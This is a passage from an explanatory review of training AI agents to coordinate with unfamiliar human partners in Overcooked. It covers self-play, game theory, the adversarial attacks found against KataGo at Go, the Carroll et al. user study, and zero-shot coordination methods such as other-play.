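The two measures differed most clearly on "diverse starts", a method in which training episodes begin from states in recordings of people playing together. Agents trained this way generally passed more tests, although in one kitchen, agents trained with the planner did worse on the partner tests. Average reward, however, stayed about the same for agents trained with behaviour-cloned models and fell for those trained with the planner, so the method would have seemed useless or harmful if judged by reward alone.

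Average reward hides such failures because it weights every state by how often it comes up. If a stray dish makes an agent freeze for one whole episode in 50, average reward falls by just 2%. Testing with real people didn't solve the problem either, because people varied so much in preliminary experiments that the researchers would have needed very large samples to detect a difference in robustness.

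The tests have the opposite weakness, because the researchers added situations that they had seen trained agents handle badly, either while watching them or while playing with them. The pass rate therefore describes how an agent copes with situations chosen to be difficult, not how often a person would run into them or how many points the team would lose.

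## Why the same training works better against opponents than with partners

Agents trained by self-play have done well against human experts at competitive games such as Go and StarCraft, even though they never met humans in training. Carroll and colleagues argue that a human opponent is therefore a distributional shift for these agents, just as a human partner is. They hypothesize that the agents succeed anyway because the games are competitive, so an opponent's mistakes help the agent, whereas a partner's mistakes would hurt it.

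The claim that the agents never met humans holds best for Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) recounts how the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi through self-play and search, without learning from human games. StarCraft is a weaker example because DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games.

### Two small games

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the argument with two game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, and then the human does the same. These payoffs fit their description of both games:

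| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, the numbers are the agent's reward, which the human tries to keep low. If the agent goes left, a good opponent also goes left, and the agent gets 1. If the agent goes right, it gets at least 3 whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore goes right and expects 3. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

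In the cooperative game, both players receive the number in the table. The agent goes left because it expects the human to go right, which would give them both 8. If the human makes a mistake and goes left, they both get 1, the worst result in the table.

Going right was the safer option for the cooperative agent. Suppose the human picks the worse branch with probability q. Going left then earns 8 − 7q on average and going right earns 7 − 4q, so going right is better when q is above one third. But an agent that has trained only with a partner who never makes this mistake has only seen q = 0, so it learns to go left.

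### A floor and a ceiling

The same contrast holds in much larger games. Let J be the agent's expected score, and let the agent's policy π* and the other player's policy ρ* form a Nash equilibrium, so the other player cannot do better by switching to another policy h.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so doing better means lowering J. Since no switch can lower it,

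J(π*, h) ≥ J(π*, ρ*) for every h

In a common-payoff game, doing better means raising J. Since no switch can raise it,

J(π*, h) ≤ J(π*, ρ*) for every h

In a zero-sum game such as Go, an agent that has learned an equilibrium policy will get at least the equilibrium score against any opponent, even one who plays nothing like its copy. In a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, no new partner can score higher with π* than ρ* does, but the equilibrium doesn't guarantee a minimum score.

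The floor explains why an agent wouldn't collapse against a human, but not why it wins. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random only averages a draw against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. An agent that plays the equilibrium forgoes what it could have gained by exploiting a weak opponent, as *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes. A program can beat experts at Go only if they make mistakes that its policy can exploit.

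An agent in a common-payoff game can also guarantee a minimum score by choosing the policy with the best worst case, but that minimum is often too low to be useful. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone, so every agent scores zero with a partner who stands still.

### Equilibria that don't mix

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and two players who trained separately may have learned different ones. In a zero-sum game, this does no harm. Let (π1, ρ1) and (π2, ρ2) both be equilibria, where the π player wants J to be high and the ρ player wants it to be low. Neither player gains by switching, so

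J(π1, ρ1) ≤ J(π1, ρ2) ≤ J(π2, ρ2) ≤ J(π2, ρ1) ≤ J(π1, ρ1)

The first step holds because ρ1 is a best reply to π1, so ρ2 can't push the score lower. The second holds because π2 is a best reply to ρ2, and the other two follow in the same way. The chain ends where it began, so all four scores are equal. A policy from one equilibrium therefore does just as well against a policy from another, a property game theorists call interchangeability.

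Common-payoff games don't have this property. Take two cooks in Coordination Ring who each commit to a direction, with invented scores:

| | Clockwise | Counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Clockwise** | 10 | 0 |
| **Counterclockwise** | 0 | 10 |

The game has two equilibria: both agents go clockwise, or both go counterclockwise. Self-play could find either, and the resulting agent would score a perfect 10 with a copy of itself. But a clockwise agent and a counterclockwise agent score 0 together, even though each plays correctly by the standards of its own training.

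The same table can also describe a zero-sum game, in which the first player wants to match and the second wants to avoid matching. Neither habit is stable in this game, because the second player would always switch away from it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which guarantees the first player an average of 5. Competing players therefore have a reason to avoid the predictable habits that they would be rewarded for when cooperating.

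Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

### Trained networks only approximate an equilibrium

The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, but a network may still be some way from one even after long training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but simpler versions may not. *GARIP* (2026) tested plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors, with each player making small changes that improved its result against the other's current policy. After 5,000 steps, the two players' potential gains from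 switching to a best response totalled 1.999, about as bad as if each had settled on a single move. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past behaviour, reduced the total to 0.025.

Training that ends near an equilibrium, rather than exactly at one, would weaken the agent's guarantee only slightly. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's worst-case score is then at most 2ε below what an exact equilibrium guarantees. Its score against its training opponent may already be ε below that guarantee, and a different opponent can lower it by another ε. In Leduc Hold'em, a poker game small enough for researchers to compute an equilibrium, the two networks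 in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) came close to matching an equilibrium player but never quite did.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute ε for a Go program. But researchers can find a lower bound on ε by training an opponent to beat the program and measuring how often that opponent wins.

### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. More "visits" per move mean a deeper search.

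The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and faced weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

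Repeating the attack against this protected version produced a very different opponent. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 100% | 1,048 |
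| 4,096 visits (with the passing rule) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. An agent with an exact equilibrium policy would win at least half its games against anyone if the players took each colour equally often, but KataGo falls far short of that guarantee. The adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

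People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than top human players. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start but was not confident he could do so consistently.

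### What defences have achieved

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from them. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again on later networks, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case they trained fresh adversaries against the defended program:

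| Defence | Search by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All three adversaries captured rings. Another learned a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

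Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. When they combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. However, they tested the network on 24 existing games by the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy. The Go networks in this test had also learned from human games instead of self-play.

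KataGo's developers switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, according to KataGo's training site. Tseng and colleagues tested their attacks only on KataGo networks up to May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable the new ones are. But Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost to the ring attack, so the change of architecture alone is little reason to expect immunity.

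The likely cause, as in Overcooked, is that some situations rarely arise in self-play. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer explains that self-play produces too few rings for the network to learn how to handle them. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

Competition still gives self-play an advantage. If a Go agent plays badly in some position, its copy can win by steering the game there, which gives the agent practice in that position. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find the easy exploits. In Overcooked, the copy earns more by avoiding states that the agent handles badly, so those weaknesses can persist even when they would be easy to find.

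Many people had played KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. By contrast, a partner in Overcooked could cause the two-pot stall just by filling the other pot.

### Mixed teams in Dota and Capture the Flag

Teams of humans and AI agents have also done well in Dota and in Capture the Flag, a team game in the video game Quake. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination, so these results don't necessarily show that the agents coordinate well with people.

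The reply is plausible, because a team can win without good teamwork if one player is strong enough. Suppose an agent adds 10 points to its team's score through its own skill and loses the team 3 by coordinating badly. It is still a better teammate than a human who adds 5 and loses none. In these games, the mixed team also plays against another team, so the agent can benefit from its opponents' mistakes.

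But Carroll and colleagues offer no measurement to support the reply. A direct test would pair people with agents that are equally strong individually, some trained only with copies of themselves and others with varied teammates, and measure which do better. Capture the Flag makes the comparison harder to interpret because its agents trained in a population and so had already played with teammates other than their own copies.

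Individual ability can't be the whole explanation in Overcooked either, since self-play agents did well with unfamiliar partners in *ZSC-Eval*'s tests of Forced Coordination, a layout where neither cook can complete an order alone.

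## What happened with human models and with real people

Two predictions follow from the argument so far. A self-play agent should score much lower with a person than with a copy of itself, and an agent should do better if its training partner plays more like a person. Carroll and colleagues tested both, first in simulation with a human proxy and then with 60 people. The simulated results fit both predictions well. The results with people also support them, but less strongly, and one of the main comparisons depends on which games the researchers excluded.

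### The recordings and the two human models

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. Each game ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as a test episode. The researchers dropped games that ended early and games in which the pair scored below a cutoff:

| Kitchen | Cutoff (points per game) | Games kept |
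|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

They describe the cutoffs as roughly what one person could score alone, but that can't be literally true of the cutoff for Forced Coordination, where a cook working alone can't score.

For each kitchen, the researchers divided the games at random into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloned model on each. One, called the training model here, could serve as a partner during training. They kept the other, the human proxy, for the tests. Every game supplied two recordings, one per cook, so each kitchen had about 36,000 timesteps of individual play, split between its two models.

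This is very little data for a neural network, so the researchers gave the models a hand-made summary of the kitchen instead of the full grid to help them generalise. The summary had 64 numbers, mostly the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot in each stage of filling and cooking. The researchers trained five versions of each model and picked one of each by hand, so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training model. An imitator usually plays a little worse than the person it copies, so the higher-scoring proxy was a more realistic stand-in for a person.

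### The agents

| Agent | Partner it trained or planned with |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | A copy of itself |
| Population agent | The other agents in a group of three |
| Joint planner | An imagined partner who follows the best joint plan |
| Imitation agent | None (it is the training model, playing in the agent's place) |
| Human-trained agent | The training model |
| Human-aware planner | The training model |
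| Gold standard | The human proxy itself |

The population agent came from population-based training with a group of three agents. Every pair in the group played together, and each agent learned while its partner stayed fixed. Each copy that replaced the worst agent had some of its learning settings raised or lowered by a quarter.

For the human-trained agent, Carroll and colleagues treated the training model as part of the kitchen. If h(b | s) is the probability that the model takes action b in state s, and T gives the probability of the next state once both cooks have acted, the agent faces a one-player game with

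P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

If the human model is standing in front of the pot and steps away 70% of the time, then for the agent, the square by the pot becomes free 70% of the time. PPO can learn in this game as in any other, and the best policy it could find is the best response to the model.

Pairing the agent with the training model from the start worked badly in most kitchens. The model could already make soup, so the agent let it earn the points and never became good at the game. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the training model. The exception was Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone. The agent had to learn its part from the start, so the researchers used no self-play.

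### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues averaged each learned agent's score over 100 episodes, and they repeated the training from five random starting points. They published the scores as bar charts, without a table of values. The general order, from highest to lowest, was:

1. Two copies of the self-play agent
2. The gold standard with the proxy
3. The human-trained agent with the proxy
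4. The imitation agent with the proxy
5. The self-play agent with the proxy

Like the self-play agent, the population agent scored very well in training but then struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had never learned from the game's score.

The gold standard matters because a score can drop simply because the new partner is slow. Write S for the self-play agent, G for the gold standard and H for the proxy. The drop then splits into two parts:

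J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains even for an agent trained with this exact partner, and the second is the additional loss from training with a different partner. In an invented example, two self-play copies score 200 together, the gold standard scores 150 with the proxy, and the self-play agent scores 90 with the proxy. Of the 110 points lost, 50 are due to the proxy's weaknesses and 60 to the agent's training. If the human-trained agent scores 130 with the proxy, it recovers 40 of those 60. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between the training model and the proxy.

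This split is only as reliable as the gold standard, which was itself learned imperfectly. The first bracket seems to have been negative in one case. Carroll and colleagues remark that in one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, "the human-AI team beats the AI-AI team". The "human" is the proxy, because the chart they refer to shows simulated games. The paper doesn't name the proxy's AI partner, but it is almost certainly the human-trained agent, because the remark comes in a passage about that agent and, according to the chart's caption, self-play agents do much worse with the proxy than with themselves. The AI-AI team is two copies of the self-play agent.

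The remark probably reflects how hard it was to learn the proxy's role in this kitchen by trial and error. It is not evidence that self-play agents work better with people than with each other.

The planners were too slow to run in more than two kitchens, so the researchers simulated only 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four. The joint planner outscored the self-play agents when paired with itself, but with the proxy it scored far below a planner that knew how the proxy would act. The human-aware planner, which relied only on the training model, also did badly. It often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the episode and scored little or nothing. To keep the calculations manageable, both the planner and its partner always took their most likely action, so neither could break the loop by chance.

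Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, repeated the comparison between self-play and human-trained agents with new recordings of five games per kitchen. They also changed the learning algorithm and gave the agents memory and images of the kitchen as input. When each agent was paired with a human proxy, the human-trained agent again scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, averaged over the five kitchens. The simulated result therefore doesn't depend on one set of recordings or one kind of network.

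Both experiments favour the human-trained agent, however, because its training partner and test partner were built by the same modelling method from the same batch of recordings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, which is why they ran the user study.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each participant played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent (self-play, population or human-trained), so each kind had an average of 20 human partners. Episodes lasted 400 timesteps, and the participants knew that their partner was an AI.

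The human-trained agent did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The researchers tested the overall difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio, called F, is close to 1 on average if the kind of agent makes no difference. Here it was 6.49, with 2 and 224 degrees of freedom (p < .01). When they compared the agents in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons, the human-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

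Carroll and colleagues suggest that the results varied between kitchens because the agent needed both a good human model and reinforcement learning that worked well. Both conditions held in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, where the agent trained with the human model, paired with a person, outscored two people playing together. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the human model was very poor, so the agent had learned to expect a partner quite unlike a real person.

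A human-agent pair could outscore two people without coordinating any better, because the agent can act at every timestep while people often pause. The comparison between the three agents is more informative because they all had this advantage.

A peer reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens. The overall test pools all five, so it supports a general advantage for the human-trained agent but doesn't establish one in each kitchen. Another reviewer noted that the people in the original recordings seemed to have played the kitchens in a fixed order and might have improved as they went. The user study used the same order, which makes it hard to compare kitchens but affects all three agents equally.

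### The excluded games

Before running these tests, Carroll and colleagues reviewed the games by hand and removed 41: 15 with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-trained agent. This was about one game in seven, if everyone played once in each kitchen. Some of the removed games were broken because the person did nothing or the episode ended early. In many others, the participant seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating with it.

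With the excluded games restored, the human-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = .06). Its advantage over the population agent was still significant (p < .01). The overall F statistic fell to 4.10, with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom.

It makes sense to leave such games out, because a person who blocks the agent on purpose isn't trying to cooperate, and their games add random variation that can hide a real difference. Carroll and colleagues report that putting the games back barely changed the average scores but made the standard errors larger. The exclusions were also spread fairly evenly over the agents, and the self-play agent had the fewest.

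But deciding which games to remove involved judgement, and the researchers don't say whether the person deciding knew which agent was playing. The agent may also affect how people play. Someone stuck behind an agent that won't move might give up and start testing it, and removing that game would leave part of the agent's failure out of the results.

Some of the published statistics also look wrong. An F of 4.10 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to p ≈ .018, but the paper reports p < .01. The second number of degrees of freedom should rise by one for each restored game, but it rises by 26 instead of 41, so some games were probably still missing. The size of that number also suggests that the test treated every game as independent, although each participant played up to five. People who play well in one kitchen tend to play well in others, so 20 people playing five games each provide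 less evidence than 100 people playing one. The true p-values are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

These caveats don't reverse the result, but the evidence against self-play with real people is a moderate effect in a fairly small study, while the effect in simulation was large.

### Why the effect was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the training model resembles the proxy more than it resembles a real person, so some of what the agent learned from it didn't carry over to people. The second is that people, unlike the proxy, can work out during a game how to get good results from an awkward partner. This helps the self-play agent most, because the human-trained agent gives them less to work around.

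The two experiments are also hard to compare because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and updated the simulated results, but didn't repeat the study with people. The agents in the simulated results are therefore not quite the same as the ones people played with, which may explain part of the difference in effect size.

### Did the agent need a human-like partner or just a noisy one?

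A self-play copy is fairly predictable by the end of training, while the training model behaves more randomly, so an agent paired with the model sees a wider range of states. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this explained the whole benefit, which would mean that any sufficiently random partner would have worked as well and the human recordings were unnecessary. They thought this unlikely and gave two pieces of evidence.

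Population-based training should make agents more robust, yet the population agent failed in the same way. This is weak evidence, because the population had so little variety. It had three members, and each time a copy of the best replaced the worst, two of the three resumed training from the same policy. Strouse and colleagues add that agents who train together in a common-payoff game have an incentive to settle on the same way of playing, so training a population can end up much like self-play.

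The other evidence is that the joint planner can find a good plan from any state and still did badly with the proxy. This rules out one version of the explanation, since being able to handle every state was not enough. But a noisy training partner also gives an agent practice with someone who doesn't do what it expects, which the planner never had. The planner's failure is therefore compatible with the idea that training with a noisy partner would have been enough.

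The human-aware planner's results give the noise explanation some support. The planner used the same human model as the human-trained agent but did much worse with the proxy. A roughly correct model of the partner didn't help when the planner relied on every detail of it. The human-trained agent had practised with a model that sampled its actions at random, so it had to learn to play in a way that worked across many different continuations. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the planner's loops may have arisen only from the rule that both players always take their most likely action.

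The most direct test came in response to the reviewers, when Carroll and colleagues built an extra partner on a principle called noisy optimality. Such a partner usually picks the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, and it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the standard form, the probability of an option a with expected value Q(a) is

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

With β = 0, every option is equally likely. With β = 1, an option worth 10 is chosen over one worth 8 about 88% of the time, and with β = 3 it is almost always chosen. The extra partner used this rule to choose a goal, such as fetching an onion, and then to choose each action towards it. The researchers set β so that the play looked human, without fitting the partner to the recordings.

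The researchers trained an agent with this noisy, hand-built partner and tested it with the human proxy. It scored higher than the self-play agent and lower than the human-trained agent, so some of the benefit was available without imitation learning. The recordings seem to have added something more, but it isn't clear what. The hand-built partner may have been less like a person, or just less varied or less skilled, and the researchers thought they could probably have improved it with more time. They also tested only with the proxy, which favours an agent trained with a closely related model.

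Testing whether a training partner needs to resemble a person would require two partners that are equally skilled and equally random, only one of which resembles a person. For example, researchers could add random actions to a self-play agent until it visits about as many different states as the human model does, then train a new agent with it. If the new agent did as well with real people as the agent trained with the human model, human likeness would be unnecessary.

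Strouse and colleagues later found that human-trained agents did badly with untrained partners, so any robustness they gained from the human model was narrow. In the same experiments, fictitious co-play, a method that trains with a varied set of partners and no human data, scored higher with the human proxy than the human-trained agent did. Carroll and colleagues had said in 2019 that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

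### What the human model got wrong

The behaviour-cloned models were good enough to improve an agent, but their weaknesses also limited it. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, most of the models did about as well with a copy of themselves as the average person did with another person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse. Strouse and colleagues saw the same split with their own recordings, so it probably comes more from the kitchens and the method than from a few unlucky games. One likely reason is that good play in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit involves passing onions across a counter, so work stops if either model hesitates or wanders off. In the other kitchens, a cook can often finish the soup alone.

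*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* reports that 58% of all recorded human actions are "do nothing". A model that always predicted "do nothing" would be right 58% of the time but never make any soup, so accuracy in predicting single actions is a poor measure of how well a model plays. The human models also have no memory. A person may pause to think and then walk straight to the pot, but a memoryless model with the same overall frequencies chooses anew at every timestep whether to stand still, so its pauses are scattered along the route.

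The random actions that free a stuck model could also falsely teach an agent that a partner blocking its way will soon move if it waits. This may be another reason why the human-trained agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish in Coordination Ring, even when a person was in the way. Carroll and colleagues don't connect the two.

This is one instance of a wider problem that they do describe. Playing with an agent can lead the human models into states that appear in none of the recordings, and reinforcement learning will exploit any error the models make there that earns points. They suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the model on the new games.

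A human model that misses some of the ways people play is also a flawed test partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by learned human models with the original human games in the Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts. It found that the models covered only part of the range of human play and concluded that tests with them can't give a complete comparison of training methods. Failing with the kinds of people the models don't reproduce wouldn't lower an agent's score in such a test.

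The 2026 experiments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* still used these recordings, with 30% of the games set aside to train the proxy. The proxy had five training games per kitchen, and only three in Forced Coordination, so at most six people's play represented all human partners there.

The last limitation is that the human model does not learn during a game, and more recordings would not fix this. It follows the same rule at the 400th timestep as at the first, whatever its partner has done in between. Training with this model therefore gives an agent no incentive to behave consistently so that a person can learn its habits, or to anticipate that someone who has collided with it twice will take another route the third time.

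## Zero-shot coordination: unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

A human model can only be as good as the recordings it learns from, so much of the research on unfamiliar partners leaves human data out. Researchers train several agents separately and then test whether these agents can work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars. Several firms each build a car, and the cars will meet every day in traffic situations that are new to them. The firms can't train their cars together, but they can agree beforehand on a training method, and the problem is which method to choose.

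In zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, the partners meet for one game, neither has seen the other play, and neither policy changes during the game. Each agent can also rely on its partner having trained for this kind of meeting.

Ad hoc teamwork is a related problem in which the teammates may be bad at working with strangers. For example, a robot might join a soccer team it has never met and have to adapt to how its teammates play. Researchers usually let the robot learn about its teammates during the game.

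In a small game from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents that train together by self-play settle on one of the nine, and different pairs settle on different levers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent built for ad hoc teamwork with such partners would pull one of the nine at random, because those partners never pull the tenth. It would match its partner one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Two agents trained for zero-shot coordination should both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

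Playing with a person is a different problem again because the person didn't learn the game by the agent's training method, has habits from elsewhere and may change their play during the episode. Carroll and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent a model of recorded human play, but in zero-shot coordination the agent gets no recordings of its future partner.

### Cross-play and the gap

Researchers measure zero-shot coordination by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the score of two runs, A and B, as

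J_XP(A, B) = ½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where A₁ is run A's policy for the first cook and B₂ is run B's policy for the second. The formula has two terms because the cooks may have different jobs, as in Forced Coordination, so each run has to supply each cook once. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score over all pairs of runs. Dividing it by the self-play score gives the proportional loss that Lanctot and colleagues used.

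In the Coordination Ring example, a pair scores 10 if both cooks go in the same direction and 0 if they don't. If five of ten separately trained agents always go clockwise and five always go counterclockwise, each agent matches four of its nine partners from other runs. The average cross-play score is then 4.4, so the gap from the self-play score of 10 is 5.6. If all ten agents had happened to go clockwise, the gap would be zero.

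Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for tests with people. They reason that agents that can't cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. Good cross-play is therefore a sensible requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will do well with people. In a somewhat harder test, which Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call held-out cross-play in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the partners come from different training methods, but they are all still AI agents.

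### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed a method called other-play for cases where separate runs make different choices between equivalent options. It relies on the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states and actions that leaves the rules unchanged:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

Here a stands for both players' actions. The rewards must also stay the same, and so must what each player can observe in games with hidden information. For example, if a robot is in a square room with its goal at the centre, turning the room upside down and swapping the actions "up" and "down" leaves the robot with the same problem.

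A symmetry can relabel a policy as well. If π goes up to reach the goal, then in this example φ(π) goes down from the mirrored position. Other-play looks for the policy that does best with a randomly relabelled partner:

π* = argmax E[J(π1, φ(π2))], with φ drawn at random from the game's symmetries

Ordinary self-play is the special case in which φ never changes anything.

In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, while the 0.9 lever always stays where it is. Suppose the policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x. Its expected score with a relabelled partner is

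0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

This is 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, and no value of x in between gives more than 0.9. An agent trained with other-play therefore chooses the one lever that a self-play agent would avoid.

For larger games, the researchers draw a random relabelling for each agent at the start of each episode and let the agent see and act through it. In the card game Hanabi, they shuffled the names of the colours, so a pair could no longer agree that "red" had some secret meaning. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed. The highest possible score is 25:

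| Training method in Hanabi | With training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task, predicting whether a card could be played, improved cross-play even without other-play. Hu and colleagues attributed this to agents acting more on solid information about the cards.

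Other-play can't remove every convention. One agent in these experiments used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues found a related flaw in the argument that other-play is the best method. The argument assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. If several incompatible policies do, separate training runs may produce different ones.

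Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared rule for breaking such ties would solve the problem as they formalised it. But they found this answer unsatisfactory, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary rules agreed in advance. They suggested allowing designers to share high-level ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds.

### Would other-play fix the two-pot habit?

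If swapping the two pots were a symmetry of the Asymmetric Advantages layout, other-play would discourage an agent from using only the top pot. Half the time, its relabelled partner would serve only from the bottom pot, so the agent would have to learn to use both.

But the swap isn't a symmetry, because a symmetry must leave the rules unchanged, and in the sketch of this kitchen the right-hand cook loads each onion one timestep faster at the top pot. Two strangers can therefore each single out the top pot, as they can the 0.9 lever. Other-play would give them no reason to learn about the other pot.

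Coordination Ring comes closer to having the right symmetry. If we reflect its map across the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, the onions land on onions, the pots land on pots, and clockwise becomes counterclockwise. But the reflection also swaps the dishes with the serving point, so it changes the game. If the two directions are about equally good, then, as in the situation Treutlein and colleagues describe, there are two incompatible solutions and other-play gives no basis for choosing between them.

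Gessler and colleagues note that other-play is hard to use in Overcooked in practice because researchers have to know the symmetries beforehand, and these differ from layout to layout. Benintendi and colleagues illustrate another problem using a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops them from relying on a rule such as "always pick green", but it gives them no other way to settle on a card, so without a further signal they would match one time in five.

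### Three reasons for a gap

So far, we have attributed the gap to separate training runs choosing different conventions. Gessler and colleagues argue that this is only one of three causes, and that researchers have often blamed conventions for failures they didn't cause.

Weak learning is another cause of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Training runs can be unstable or get stuck on a poor strategy. Suppose nine agents score 200 with their copies and with each other, but a tenth never learned to serve soup, so every pair that includes it scores 0. The average self-play score is 180 and the average cross-play score is 160, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from the tenth agent.

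The remaining cause is that agents are brittle in unfamiliar states. Even when two agents have learned much the same routine, small differences in path or timing can lead them into such states and make them fail.

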